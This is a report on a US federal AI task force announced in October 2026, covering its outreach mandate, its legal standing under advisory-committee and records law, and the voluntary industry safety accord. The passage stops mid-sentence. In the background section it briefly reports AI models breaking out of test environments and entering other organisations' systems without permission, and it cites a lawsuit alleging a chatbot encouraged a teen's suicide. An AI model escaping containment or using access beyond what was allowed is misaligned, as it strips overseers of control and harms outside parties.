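# The Super Intelligence Force's mandate to engage consumers, religious groups and infrastructure providers

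## The October 2026 announcement and its background

The Super Intelligence Force is a group of senior US federal officials formed to coordinate the government's work on artificial intelligence. President Donald Trump announced it on Truth Social, his social media site, on Sunday 4 October 2026, a month before the midterm elections. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (DNI), who oversees the US intelligence agencies, leads the force. Part of its job is to engage people outside government, whom Trump listed as consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, critical infrastructure providers and AI companies. Critical infrastructure means systems such as power, water, banking and hospitals, whose failure would gravely harm the country.

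The list is an unusual assignment for an intelligence chief. Leaders of the AI companies had signed an agreement with Trump at the White House five days earlier. Nobody from the other four groups appears in the main news accounts of that meeting.

### What Trump wrote

Trump wrote that the force will "coordinate the Federal Government's engagement with" five groups outside the government: "Consumers, Public Interest Groups, Religious Organizations, Critical Infrastructure Providers, and Super Intelligence Companies." NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) quotes the sentence and links to Trump's post. News organizations have quoted nothing else about the force's mandate toward these groups. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the last group is AI companies.

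A second sentence, quoted in full in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026), gives the force's aim: to coordinate the government's work so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", a technology that "many say is bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and the Internet". Trump also wrote of something that "will protect the interests, and improve the lives, of all Americans", but the grammar leaves it unclear whether he meant the force, the country or the technology. ABC News took him to mean the force, which is the natural reading for a government announcement. On that reading, the force aims both to keep America in the lead and to protect and benefit all Americans, and these aims can conflict. A public interest group that wants slower development would be asking the force to give up some of that lead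 to better protect and benefit Americans.

It is unclear how the outreach relates to either aim. Talking to churches and consumer groups might be a way to win acceptance for a technology that Trump wants to build fast, or equally a way to find out what Americans need protection from.

Read literally, the mandate has the force coordinate the whole government's contact with these groups, so a department could do the talking while Clayton's group kept the conversations consistent. Reporters paraphrased it more loosely. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune, reports that the force "will reach out to" the groups itself. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to lead US AI developments* describes it as coordinating among the groups and the government. A meeting between one agency and one religious body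 could count as evidence that the mandate is in use on the literal reading, even if no member of the force attended, but on the looser readings Clayton or a colleague ought to be there.

Trump's sentence commits the government at most to "engagement", which is a weaker commitment than it may seem. Engagement covers any contact between government and an outside group, including a briefing at which officials talk and the group listens. Consultation is narrower, because it requires the government to ask for a group's views before it decides. Inviting pastors to a presentation on how to spot AI-generated fraud would be engagement, while asking them what rules AI companions for children should follow, when those rules were still open, would be consultation.

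The force reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune. The announcement came as a social media post, and the legal standing this gives the force is a separate question.

### Who sits on the force

NPR and Fortune both name three members besides Clayton. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. Scott Kupor directs the Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal civil service. Emil Michael is under secretary of defense for research and engineering, in effect the Pentagon's chief technology officer. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026), a Washington Examiner story, adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

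These versions are compatible. Both shorter lists open with the word "include", which leaves room for more names, and the Examiner reports that the force "will also include" the other two. The fullest list has six people, including Clayton. Only Carter's report names Vance and Bessent, so their membership is slightly less certain than that of the other four. As vice president, Vance also outranks the group's leader, and it would be useful to know whether he is a working member or is there mainly to add prestige.

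Some members have an obvious tie to one of the named groups. Ferguson's agency exists partly to protect consumers, and Bessent's department deals with banks, which count as critical infrastructure. Michael and Kupor seem more likely to have been chosen to cover the government's own use of AI, in the armed forces and the civil service, though Trump did not explain his choices in the passages that reporters quoted. No member has a similarly obvious tie to religious organizations or public interest groups.

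On 29 September, Trump told reporters that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with people who misuse powerful AI. Duball pointed out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the FTC was missing from that list. Five days later, FTC chairman Ferguson was on the force.

Before becoming director of national intelligence, Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock and bond markets, and then served as United States attorney for the Southern District of New York, the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan. His Senate confirmation hearing for the intelligence post was on 15 July 2026, so he had been director for less than three months when Trump also put him in charge of the force.

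In a September interview with CNBC, which NPR summarizes, Clayton had already called super intelligence a "national security issue" and rejected calls for a pause in developing it. Other countries are continuing to develop AI, he argued, and "I don't think any American should think that that's a good strategy." This is an argument against the United States pausing alone, since it would lose ground to rivals and the technology would arrive anyway. The argument has much less force against a pause that several countries agree to and can verify, where the dispute is over whether such an agreement is achievable. The official who leads the force had thus publicly rejected one of the main things that worried groups in its mandate might ask for.

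The press called Clayton the new "AI czar", Washington's informal term for an official who coordinates one issue across the government. The first was David Sacks, a Silicon Valley investor. Trump announced his appointment in December 2024, before taking office, to advise the administration on AI and cryptocurrency policy. Sacks stepped down earlier in 2026 and became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. According to NPR, Sacks has since backed the warnings from AI company leaders and the idea of a slowdown, writing in September that those leaders should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down. Clayton, by contrast, argued that the country should not pause.

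### The warnings and the new name

The force was announced after leaders of AI companies warned publicly in September that the technology was moving fast enough to be dangerous and that AI systems might "go rogue", or act outside human control. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was the most prominent of those who wanted to slow the pace. On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that the company was "pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model".

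The companies could point to specific incidents, several of which Mascellino (2026) lists in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organizations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. Duball traces the new push for safety to the hack of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI now faces a class action over the hack. On the day of the White House meeting, The New York Times reported, based on internal emails, that OpenAI had ignored cybersecurity concerns its staff raised months before the hack.

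Trump largely dismissed the alarm. At an event on 29 September he promised that the government would not limit AI development or support calls for "guardrails". He said "I will never stifle the growth of a technology" of this size, and "we're leading by a lot." He described AI as a race with China that would have a winner and a loser. A week earlier, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two countries had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump played down the agreement, saying "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading."

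On the same day, Trump changed the government's term for AI through an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that "super intelligence", or "SI", is now the preferred federal term in official documents and communications. Existing laws keep their wording, according to Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* (2026).

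Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so a firm that sells a customer service chatbot counts as a super intelligence company. Researchers have long used "superintelligence", one word, for AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. Readers who know that meaning could wrongly take the mandate to cover only a few companies at the front of the field, or a technology that does not exist yet. The term had no settled legal definition when the force began. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft one, which put the due date in late November.

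### The September accord

The main event of 29 September was a White House lunch where Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson hosted leading AI executives. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), another Associated Press story, describes the lunch as an effort to address Americans' fears about the technology. Data centers, the large computing sites on which AI runs, have also provoked grassroots opposition from both parties, and Trump said the executives had agreed to respond with more money for local schools or steps to reduce energy costs.

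The meeting produced a voluntary agreement, the September accord. Officially it is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, though the White House also used the name "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Seven people signed it: Trump, Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The document is two pages long and one of those pages holds the signatures, so the commitments themselves fit on a single sheet. They apply to companies that train and deploy frontier models, meaning the most capable AI systems of the day, and Mascellino sets them out as four layers:

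1. The company runs internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and after release. These controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. The company should also make sure that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. A team inside the company checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes the problems they turn up.
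3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board of directors receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. According to the announcement, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

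Each layer of oversight covers the ones beneath it, and the highest is the company's own board of directors. Neither Mascellino nor NPR mentions any report to a government office or the public. The auditor is the only check from outside the company, and its effectiveness depends heavily on who chooses it and what access the company grants. NPR describes the companies as partnering with an auditor, which suggests that each picks its own.

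A company that does not comply with the accord apparently faces no consequences under it. The White House announced no enforcement mechanism, as Duball notes, and the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Johnson called it a "statement of principles". Trump called it "morally binding" and said this would be enough because, if something goes wrong, "their companies are at stake", and so they are "really going to be policing each other".

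The first half of that theory has some merit. A serious accident could ruin a company, and the lawsuit over the Hugging Face hack shows that courts can impose costs whether or not anyone has signed an accord. The second half is weaker, because rivals would need to see one another's controls to police one another, and the reports the accord calls for go to each company's own board. A competitor would most likely learn of a failure only after an incident, like everyone else.

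Outside experts were divided. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord tries to balance regulation against the freedom needed for innovation, including in safety. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, was skeptical of relying so heavily on self-policing after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society argued that only "robust legal liability, regulation" and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm, because the American people bear the consequences of the companies' unsafe decisions. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies were already doing, or had previously promised, some of what they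 agreed to. Zuckerberg offered the modest defense that "this is a start", and Amodei said that the way to address the risks was "still under discussion".

The accord matters to the mandate mostly because it shows how much access AI companies, one of the named groups, already had when the force began. Zuckerberg told reporters that the company leaders had drafted the list of principles. This went well beyond consultation, since the companies wrote the first version of the text that Trump signed. Trump also said he would consult industry before naming someone to oversee the agreement.

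The accord may also explain where the force came from. On 29 September Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". Scribner and colleagues reported that he expected to choose an AI czar within three or four days, after checking with Johnson and the Senate majority leader, John Thune. Clayton's appointment followed on the fifth day. The timing makes it fairly likely that the force is that committee and that Clayton is the accord's overseer. However, there are six names rather than about ten, and none of the passages that NPR, Fortune and ABC News quote from Trump's post mention the accord.

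### What the post leaves open

In those passages, Trump also gave no reason for choosing these five groups over others with a stake in AI, such as labor unions, schools, state governments or scientists outside the companies. He did not explain how a group gets a hearing or who speaks for "consumers", a category that includes nearly everyone in the country. He set no deadline, mentioned no budget, and did not ask the force for a report, recommendations or any other product. That makes it hard for outsiders to call the force late or its work inadequate.

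Two questions follow from this. Why did Trump name these groups? And what contact have they had with the government since he did?

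## What the force can do in law and how it could consult

Press coverage of the force's launch and first meeting cites no executive order, presidential memorandum or Federal Register notice creating it. The founding document it does describe is a charter, which the force adopted at its first official meeting on 15 October 2026, according to Gold (2026) in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. In an interview quoted in Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026), Clayton described the origin informally, saying, "The president asked that a group be put together." A signed memorandum may still exist, since presidents do not have to publish every memorandum they sign.

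### What a post can create

An executive order is easier to trace. Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* defines one as a directive to executive branch officials that carries a number, cites the authority behind it and appears in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Trump signed an order on AI and security on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register published the full text three days later as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Among other things, it directs agencies to harden federal systems against AI-enabled attacks and work with the private sector on security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Trump also used a formal order to change the government's word for AI five days before the post, so the term "super intelligence" is better documented than the force named after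 it.

This hardly matters for coordination. A president can use any form of communication, including a post, to tell subordinates to meet and work together, as long as they take it as an instruction. Subordinates do not always take a post that way. When Trump announced on Twitter in July 2017 that the military would no longer accept transgender people, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the services that nothing would change until formal direction arrived, and a memorandum followed a month later. The members of the force have met and adopted a charter, so they evidently regard the instruction as real.

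The day after the announcement, The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that Trump had not said what powers the force would have. It has almost no legal powers of its own. It can convene people, share information, settle disagreements between agencies and advise the president. It cannot write binding rules, issue subpoenas or fine anyone, because power over people outside the government has to come from the Constitution or from Congress. An executive order would not have changed that, but it could have publicly given named agencies tasks and deadlines, which would have made the force easier to hold to account.

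However, its members keep the powers of their own offices. The warning that the force's leaders sent to AI companies in October is best read as a reference to those powers. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that the leaders would not tolerate late reports of incidents, weak fixes or "a failure to take responsibility". A company does not break the law merely by ignoring the force's request to report an incident. But if it has misled its customers about the incident, the FTC can investigate and sue, though the commission acts by vote and its chairman cannot act alone. The Pentagon can give its contracts to other companies. Clayton's own office has no general power to regulate companies.

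The Justice Department has a unit with a similar name, the Super Intelligence Task Force. Bonk (2026), in *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, reported in November that the unit's job is to keep the technology from being "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad". Unlike the Super Intelligence Force, the Justice Department can prosecute people.

Trump's post set no deadline, but Clayton gave the force 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and to determine what the federal government is responsible for. Gold counts the 120 days from the adoption of the charter, which puts the deadline at 12 February 2027. The force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to a White House account that Stan cites. Scott Kupor, one of the force's leaders, told Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, that AI regulation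 might be divided among several agencies, but that it was too early to know what the group would recommend.

If an agency later turned a recommendation into a binding rule, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 would normally require it to publish a draft, accept comments from anyone and answer the significant ones. A court could strike down the rule if the agency did not. These duties do not apply to the force, because it only makes recommendations. The groups in the mandate would therefore gain a right to an answer only after the force had finished, when the main choices might already have been made.

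### Five ways to consult

Until then, officials can choose how to hear from people. The usual tools differ in how much they let outsiders see.

| Tool | Who gets in | What record it leaves | Must officials respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private meeting | Whoever officials invite | Calendars, emails, perhaps notes | No |
| Listening session | Invited guests, or people who register | An agenda, sometimes a transcript or recording | No |
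| Request for information | Anyone who can write in | Written comments, which agencies often publish | No |
| Public hearing | Chosen speakers, with an open audience | Usually a transcript and written testimony | Only if a law, such as one on rulemaking, requires it |
| Chartered advisory committee | Appointed members; the public can watch and file statements | A charter, meeting notices, minutes and reports | To Congress, if the committee publicly advises the president |

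Private meetings are fast, and people speak more frankly in them. A power company will not describe the weak points of its control systems in a public comment. But officials tend to invite people they already know. Kupor told Curi that the first priority would be to seek input from the energy, manufacturing, security and financial services industries, while the committee stayed in close touch with AI companies. The committee can do both without issuing a public notice.

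A listening session can be nearly as closed as a private meeting or nearly as open as a hearing, depending on who is invited. The US Copyright Office held four on generative AI in spring 2023, each for a different creative field, and put the transcripts online. Officials mostly listen at such sessions, so participants may leave without knowing what the officials thought of the testimony.

Hearings limit who can speak, even though anyone may be able to watch. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026), the background paper for a January 2026 hearing, lists a single witness, the director of the White House science office. Members of Congress can at least press a witness for answers at such a hearing, but an executive branch hearing outside a rulemaking may not provide that opportunity.

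Of the five methods, only a request for information reaches people officials have never heard of. But it favors those with the time and staff to write, and a large number of responses is hard to read carefully.

### When the advisory committee law applies

Advisory committees are subject to more law than the other ways the force could consult. Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) in 1972, partly because it was concerned that industry groups were advising agencies in private.

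FACA defines an advisory committee broadly, as any committee, panel, task force or similar group, or any subgroup of one, that the president or an agency establishes or uses to obtain advice or recommendations. The Supreme Court narrowed the word "uses" in *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989). The Justice Department had long asked a committee of the American Bar Association to rate candidates for judgeships, and the court held that this did not bring the committee under the act. By the same logic, the force could ask an existing church federation or trade association for its views without triggering FACA.

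The act does not cover a group made up wholly of full-time or permanent part-time federal officers and employees. Under the government's regulations, it also does not cover a meeting at which officials seek each person's views rather than the group's. This is why officials sometimes open a meeting with outsiders by saying that they are not looking for consensus. The director of national intelligence can also exempt a committee that his office establishes or uses, if he determines that it cannot comply for reasons of national security. Clayton, who leads the force, could make that determination himself, although it would be hard to defend for a panel of pastors discussing AI companions.

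If no exemption applies, the duties begin before the first meeting:

1. The government files a charter that states the committee's purpose, its expected cost and the official to whom it reports.
2. It appoints members who are fairly balanced in their points of view, and guards against undue influence by any special interest.
3. It announces each meeting in the Federal Register, normally at least 15 days ahead.
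4. It opens the meeting to the public and accepts written statements, unless an official gives legal grounds for closing it.
5. It keeps detailed minutes and makes the committee's papers available.

The charter that the force adopted in October is not a FACA charter. Groups of officials often write a charter to settle who does what, and using the word does not by itself make a group an advisory committee.

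Judges sometimes enforce these duties. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington ruled that a presidential commission on policing had violated the act. The commission's members all came from law enforcement, including state and local offices, and it had met without giving the public proper notice or access. The judge later allowed the commission's report to be released only with a disclaimer about the violation.

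Gold reported that the force agreed to commission a report on AI risk from a body of this kind, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". PCAST has up to 24 members from industry, academia and government, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025). Because many of its members are not federal employees, PCAST operates as an advisory committee, with the notices and open meetings that FACA requires. If PCAST publicly submits recommendations to the president, he must tell Congress within a year what he proposes to do about them or why he will do nothing.

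This may be the most open part of the force's work, but a subcommittee that reports only to PCAST can usually meet in private, so the public may not see the drafting. The council, whose members come from industry, academia and government, also has no seats reserved for consumers or religious organizations.

### The Cheney energy task force

Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force is the closest precedent for the force itself. President George W. Bush created it by memorandum on 29 January 2001 to develop a national energy policy. Its official members were Cheney, cabinet secretaries and other federal officials. It published its recommendations that May.

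Two advocacy groups, Judicial Watch and the Sierra Club, sued to see the task force's records. They alleged that energy executives and lobbyists had participated so fully that they were in effect members, which would have made the task force an advisory committee. They had some support from a 1993 ruling on Hillary Clinton's health care task force, in which the federal appeals court in Washington suggested that a consultant might count as a member if his role was indistinguishable from that of the other members.

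In 2004 the Supreme Court sent the Cheney case back with instructions to take greater account of the president's need for confidential advice. In *In re Cheney* (2005), all the participating judges of the appeals court sided with the vice president. They held that a presidential committee consists wholly of federal officials if the president has given nobody else a vote or, where the committee works by consensus, a veto. An outsider could attend, speak and influence the result without becoming a member, much like the aides who accompany members of Congress to hearings. The judges read the act this narrowly because a looser test would let any citizen probe the president's private deliberations on the basis of a suspicion.

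That gives officials a clear rule, but it measures formal authority, while the critics were worried about influence. The Washington Post obtained a list of the task force's contacts in 2007. By the time Cheney's staff met with environmental groups in April 2001, the task force had already held at least 40 meetings with interest groups, most of them from energy-producing industries, and a first draft was largely complete.

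By this report's analysis, which is not a legal ruling, the force very likely falls outside FACA because every member reporters have named is a federal official. It would stay outside even if AI executives attended every meeting and drafted its recommendations, provided they had no vote or veto. It could rarely or never hear from four of the named groups and still comply.

A challenger would have somewhat more to argue than in 2005. Bush's memorandum listed the members, whereas the published lists of the force's members may be incomplete. The force also has working groups, and FACA covers subgroups. Stan reports that Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the September accord. If company representatives joined that group as full members and it needed their agreement to act, it could be an advisory committee even though the force was not.

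### Access to the force's records

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency. *Meyer v. Bush* (1993), from the same appeals court, concerns whether a task force of senior officials is such an agency. Katherine Meyer asked for the records of President Ronald Reagan's Task Force on Regulatory Relief. Vice President George H. W. Bush chaired the task force, and most of its members were cabinet officers.

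The court asked how closely the task force worked with the president day to day, what authority he had given it, and whether it had a structure of its own. The task force worked closely with the president, had no real staff and, in the majority's view, could not direct anyone independently of the president and vice president. The court therefore held that it was not an agency. Judge Patricia Wald dissented, arguing that the task force had exercised real power over regulations.

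On these factors, too, the force looks more like a group of advisers than an agency. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, makes recommendations, and has no separate staff or budget on record. This is analysis, and the conclusion could change with the force's activities. Stan reports that Emil Michael will build a system through which AI companies warn the government of breaches and other problems. If the force itself ran that system and decided what companies had to do, the comparison with Reagan's advisers would weaken. In March 2025 a federal judge found that Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency was probably an agency because it seemed to have substantial independent authority. That June, the Supreme Court cautioned that a group's power to persuade does not make it an agency.

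If the force is not an agency, its files would most likely count as presidential records. Under the Presidential Records Act of 1978, the public can start requesting those records five years after a president leaves office, which for Trump means January 2034 at the earliest. Some categories can stay closed for longer.

People can still request records from the members' own agencies now. A consumer group's letter to the FTC is normally an FTC record even if it concerns the force, though exemptions may let the agency withhold parts of it. Papers produced by staff on loan are treated differently. Later in 2005 the appeals court held that papers Energy Department employees produced while assigned to Cheney's task force did not belong to the department. An organization that wants its contact with the force to be traceable would do better to write to a member's agency than to the force.

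### The 2025 call for comments

The same administration had run a much more open process a year earlier. In January 2025 Trump ordered an AI action plan within 180 days. The order, reproduced in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, assigned the writing to White House advisers working with other officials. It did not require them to consult the public, but on 6 February the National Science Foundation published a request for information on behalf of the White House science office, inviting anyone to propose priorities for the plan. Comments closed 37 days later, on 15 March. The government received 10,068 comments and put them online that April.

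The plan came out on 23 July 2025 with more than 90 policy actions. No law required the government to answer the comments or explain which ones had changed the plan, and it did neither, so their influence is hard to trace. OpenAI had asked for relief from state AI laws and for freedom to train models on copyrighted material. The plan partly met the first request by directing agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal funds, but officials may have wanted that anyway. The plan did not address copyright, on which many artists and writers had also commented, mostly opposing OpenAI's position.

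Even so, outsiders can compare what people asked for with what the government did, which they could not do when the policy from Cheney's task force appeared. The force has time to do something similar. A 37-day request opened as late as 15 December 2026 would close on 21 January 2027, leaving about three weeks before the deadline to read the replies.

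## Consumers and public interest groups

Nearly every American is a consumer, but few belong to a consumer group, and nobody can speak for all consumers at a meeting. Officials who want to hear from consumers therefore have to choose a stand-in, and the choice affects what they hear.

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why consumers organize so poorly. A household that loses $50 a year to a bad practice has little reason to spend time fighting it, while a company that earns millions from the practice can easily justify hiring a lobbyist. Households may therefore go unheard even when their combined losses exceed the company's gains.

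An agency such as the FTC can speak for consumers and has legal powers, but its leaders also answer to the president. A membership group has expertise and can argue back, but its staff choose its positions and most consumers never joined. Surveys reach a representative sample, but only on the questions the pollster thought to ask. Complaint files record real losses but leave out people who never realized they were cheated.

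"Public interest group" is an even looser term. A standard definition, from the political scientist Jeffrey Berry's *Lobbying for the People* (1977), is an organization that seeks a collective good that does not selectively benefit its members. A group that campaigns for privacy laws qualifies, because those laws protect everyone, but a trade association of AI companies does not. Public Citizen (2025), in a statement to a House subcommittee, called itself a "national public interest organization" with more than 500,000 members and supporters. The group lost the 1989 Supreme Court case on the advisory committee law.

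The term also covers digital rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, child-safety campaigns such as Common Sense Media, and AI safety organizations such as the Center for AI Safety. These groups often disagree. Many child-safety campaigners backed the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill to make platforms protect minors, while the Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed it as a threat to free speech. A think tank that sincerely believes everyone would gain from less regulation also fits Berry's definition, so officials could meet only groups that already agreed with them and still say they had engaged public interest groups.

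### Possible reasons for naming them

Scott Kupor, one of the force's leaders, came closest to giving an official reason. Two days after the announcement, he told Curi that the administration had to "demonstrate to the American people that this is good" and "take the anxieties and the concerns seriously." The first aim is to persuade the public of a conclusion the administration has already reached. The second might involve consultation, but officials can take concerns seriously without consulting the public.

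Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can work, but that safety, security and public trust require collaboration with major stakeholders, including the government. This is an outsider's argument for what the force should do, and it does not explain why Trump wrote the list.

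Another possible explanation is that whoever drafted the post simply used a familiar phrase, since officials routinely mention consumers and public interest groups when they describe whom a policy affects. This seems quite plausible to the extent that nothing else in the post explains how the outreach would work.

Whether the administration had a stronger motive depends partly on what the public thought of AI in October 2026 and what harm people believed AI was doing to them.

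### What surveys found

The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research published a poll on 1 October, three days before Trump's post. *Trump pushes ahead on AI in face of ongoing concerns* (Scanlon, 2026) reported that only 31% of US adults in the poll approved of Trump's handling of AI. The figure is weak evidence of what people think about AI itself, because someone who wants faster development and someone who wants a halt could both disapprove, and a loyal Republican or Democrat might answer without thinking about AI.

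*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 US adults, conducted from 9 to 15 June 2025. Pew asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Half were more concerned and 10% were more excited. The share who were more concerned was almost the same among Republicans (50%) and Democrats (51%), counting people who lean toward each party.

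Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that works on technology and national security, surveyed 3,128 adults in April and May 2025. They asked people whether they preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly, or developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that means fewer rules. Eighty percent preferred the rules and 9% preferred speed. Eighty-eight percent of Democrats chose the rules, compared with 79% of Republicans and independents.

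This is hard to reconcile with Trump's promise in September not to support "guardrails". But about four in five people in the same survey also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Many people evidently want both safety rules and a lead in AI. If a survey made them choose between the two and named China as the rival, the result might well be closer.

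Both surveys predate the companies' warnings and the hacking incidents of 2026, so they are a poor guide to how worried people are now. They do show that concern about AI was common among Trump's voters, which gave the administration a reason to address the public even if it cared only about its supporters.

### Chatbots, fraud and electricity bills

Surveys of general mood show little about what people want the government to do, but consumer groups make specific requests. In June 2026 the Consumer Federation of America (2026) urged Congress to pass bills on privacy, AI-generated scams, liability for dangerous chatbots, "surveillance pricing" (setting a price for each shopper from personal data) and control of data centers. The evidence of harm behind these requests varies widely.

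Many children use chatbots. Pew surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025 and found that 64% used chatbots, with about three in ten of all respondents using them every day. Most of that use may be harmless or helpful, and the figures don't measure how often chatbots hurt children. The evidence of serious harm comes mainly from individual cases. In August 2025, for example, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son. Such cases can show that a product is dangerous for some users, but not how many.

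Fraud losses are well documented, but AI's share of them is not. Americans reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, according to the FTC, 25% more than the year before. In its December testimony to Congress, Public Citizen (2025) listed "large-scale fraud" among the harms AI was already causing. That is very likely true, since AI makes it easy to clone a voice or write thousands of convincing messages. But a victim often cannot tell whether a person or a program wrote the message, so complaint files are not enough to determine how much of the increase is due to AI.

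Households can pay for AI through their electricity bills without using it. In much of the United States, utilities pay power plants in advance to be available at times of peak demand, at a price set by auction. If data centers push up expected demand faster than companies can build plants, the price rises for everyone in the region. The independent monitor of PJM, which runs the grid for about 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois, calculated that existing and expected data centers added $9.3 billion to the cost of the auction for the year from June 2025. Utilities expected this to add $16 to $18 a month to a typical household bill in parts of Ohio and Maryland.

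Big new customers can also lower electricity prices by helping to pay the grid's large fixed costs. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that, from 2019 to 2024, states where electricity demand grew fastest tended to see smaller price increases. This is compatible with the PJM increase, which took effect only after the study period. New demand lowers average prices while the grid has spare capacity and raises them when it runs short.

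Some objections to data centers concern pollution rather than utility bills. In response to the administration's 2025 AI plan, Consumer Reports said it saw "no compelling reason" to exempt data centers from federal clean air and water laws.

Of these three concerns, the force is best placed to address fraud and chatbots, because the FTC has authority over both. State utility commissions set most household electricity rates, so officials on the force could do little with a consumer group's concerns about bills except pass them on.

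### The November midterms

Trump announced the force 30 days before the midterm elections, which the Democrats won on 3 November. Scanlon reported in early October that economic issues were still voters' main concern, ahead of AI, but that several Republican candidates had broken with Trump over expanding data centers. In the Associated Press-NORC poll, 65% of adults blamed Trump's policies for higher-than-usual prices. Data centers linked AI to the complaint about prices, so AI could affect a race even if it wasn't voters' main concern.

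An early sign of this came in Georgia, where data centers were spreading quickly. In November 2025, two Democrats won seats on the state's utility commission after campaigning against rising power bills. The AI industry also put a lot of money into the midterms. Leading the Future, a political committee whose backers include OpenAI's Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favored strict AI laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival committee that supports safeguards. After the midterms, investors worried that the Democrats' victory would slow data center construction, according to a November 2026 Reuters story on that month's fall in technology shares.

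None of this shows that the election shaped Trump's list. The timing fits, but the post also came five days after the companies signed the September accord, which alone would explain the date. Real evidence would include drafts of the post, a pollster's memo recommending that Trump mention consumers, or a burst of public outreach in October that stopped after the vote. No such burst is on record, which counts slightly against the idea that the administration planned a campaign around these groups. It doesn't count against the simpler possibility that mentioning consumers in a widely reported post was the only step meant to win votes.

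### Ferguson and the FTC's investigation

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is the force's strongest link to consumers. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), published on the day of the announcement, described Clayton and Ferguson as the force's two heads, but later accounts list Ferguson as one of three vice chairs under Clayton. At its first meeting, the force set up three committees, none of which has consumers in its title. They cover reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement and responsibility, and Ferguson leads the last, according to Reuters' *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026).

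Clayton told CNBC the next day that any enforcement against AI wrongdoing would go through the FTC or the Justice Department. Dille (2026) reported in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* that the Justice Department's similarly named task force, which coordinates its criminal and civil AI cases, is also the department's main link to Clayton's group.

The FTC's main power comes from Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The two words have separate tests:

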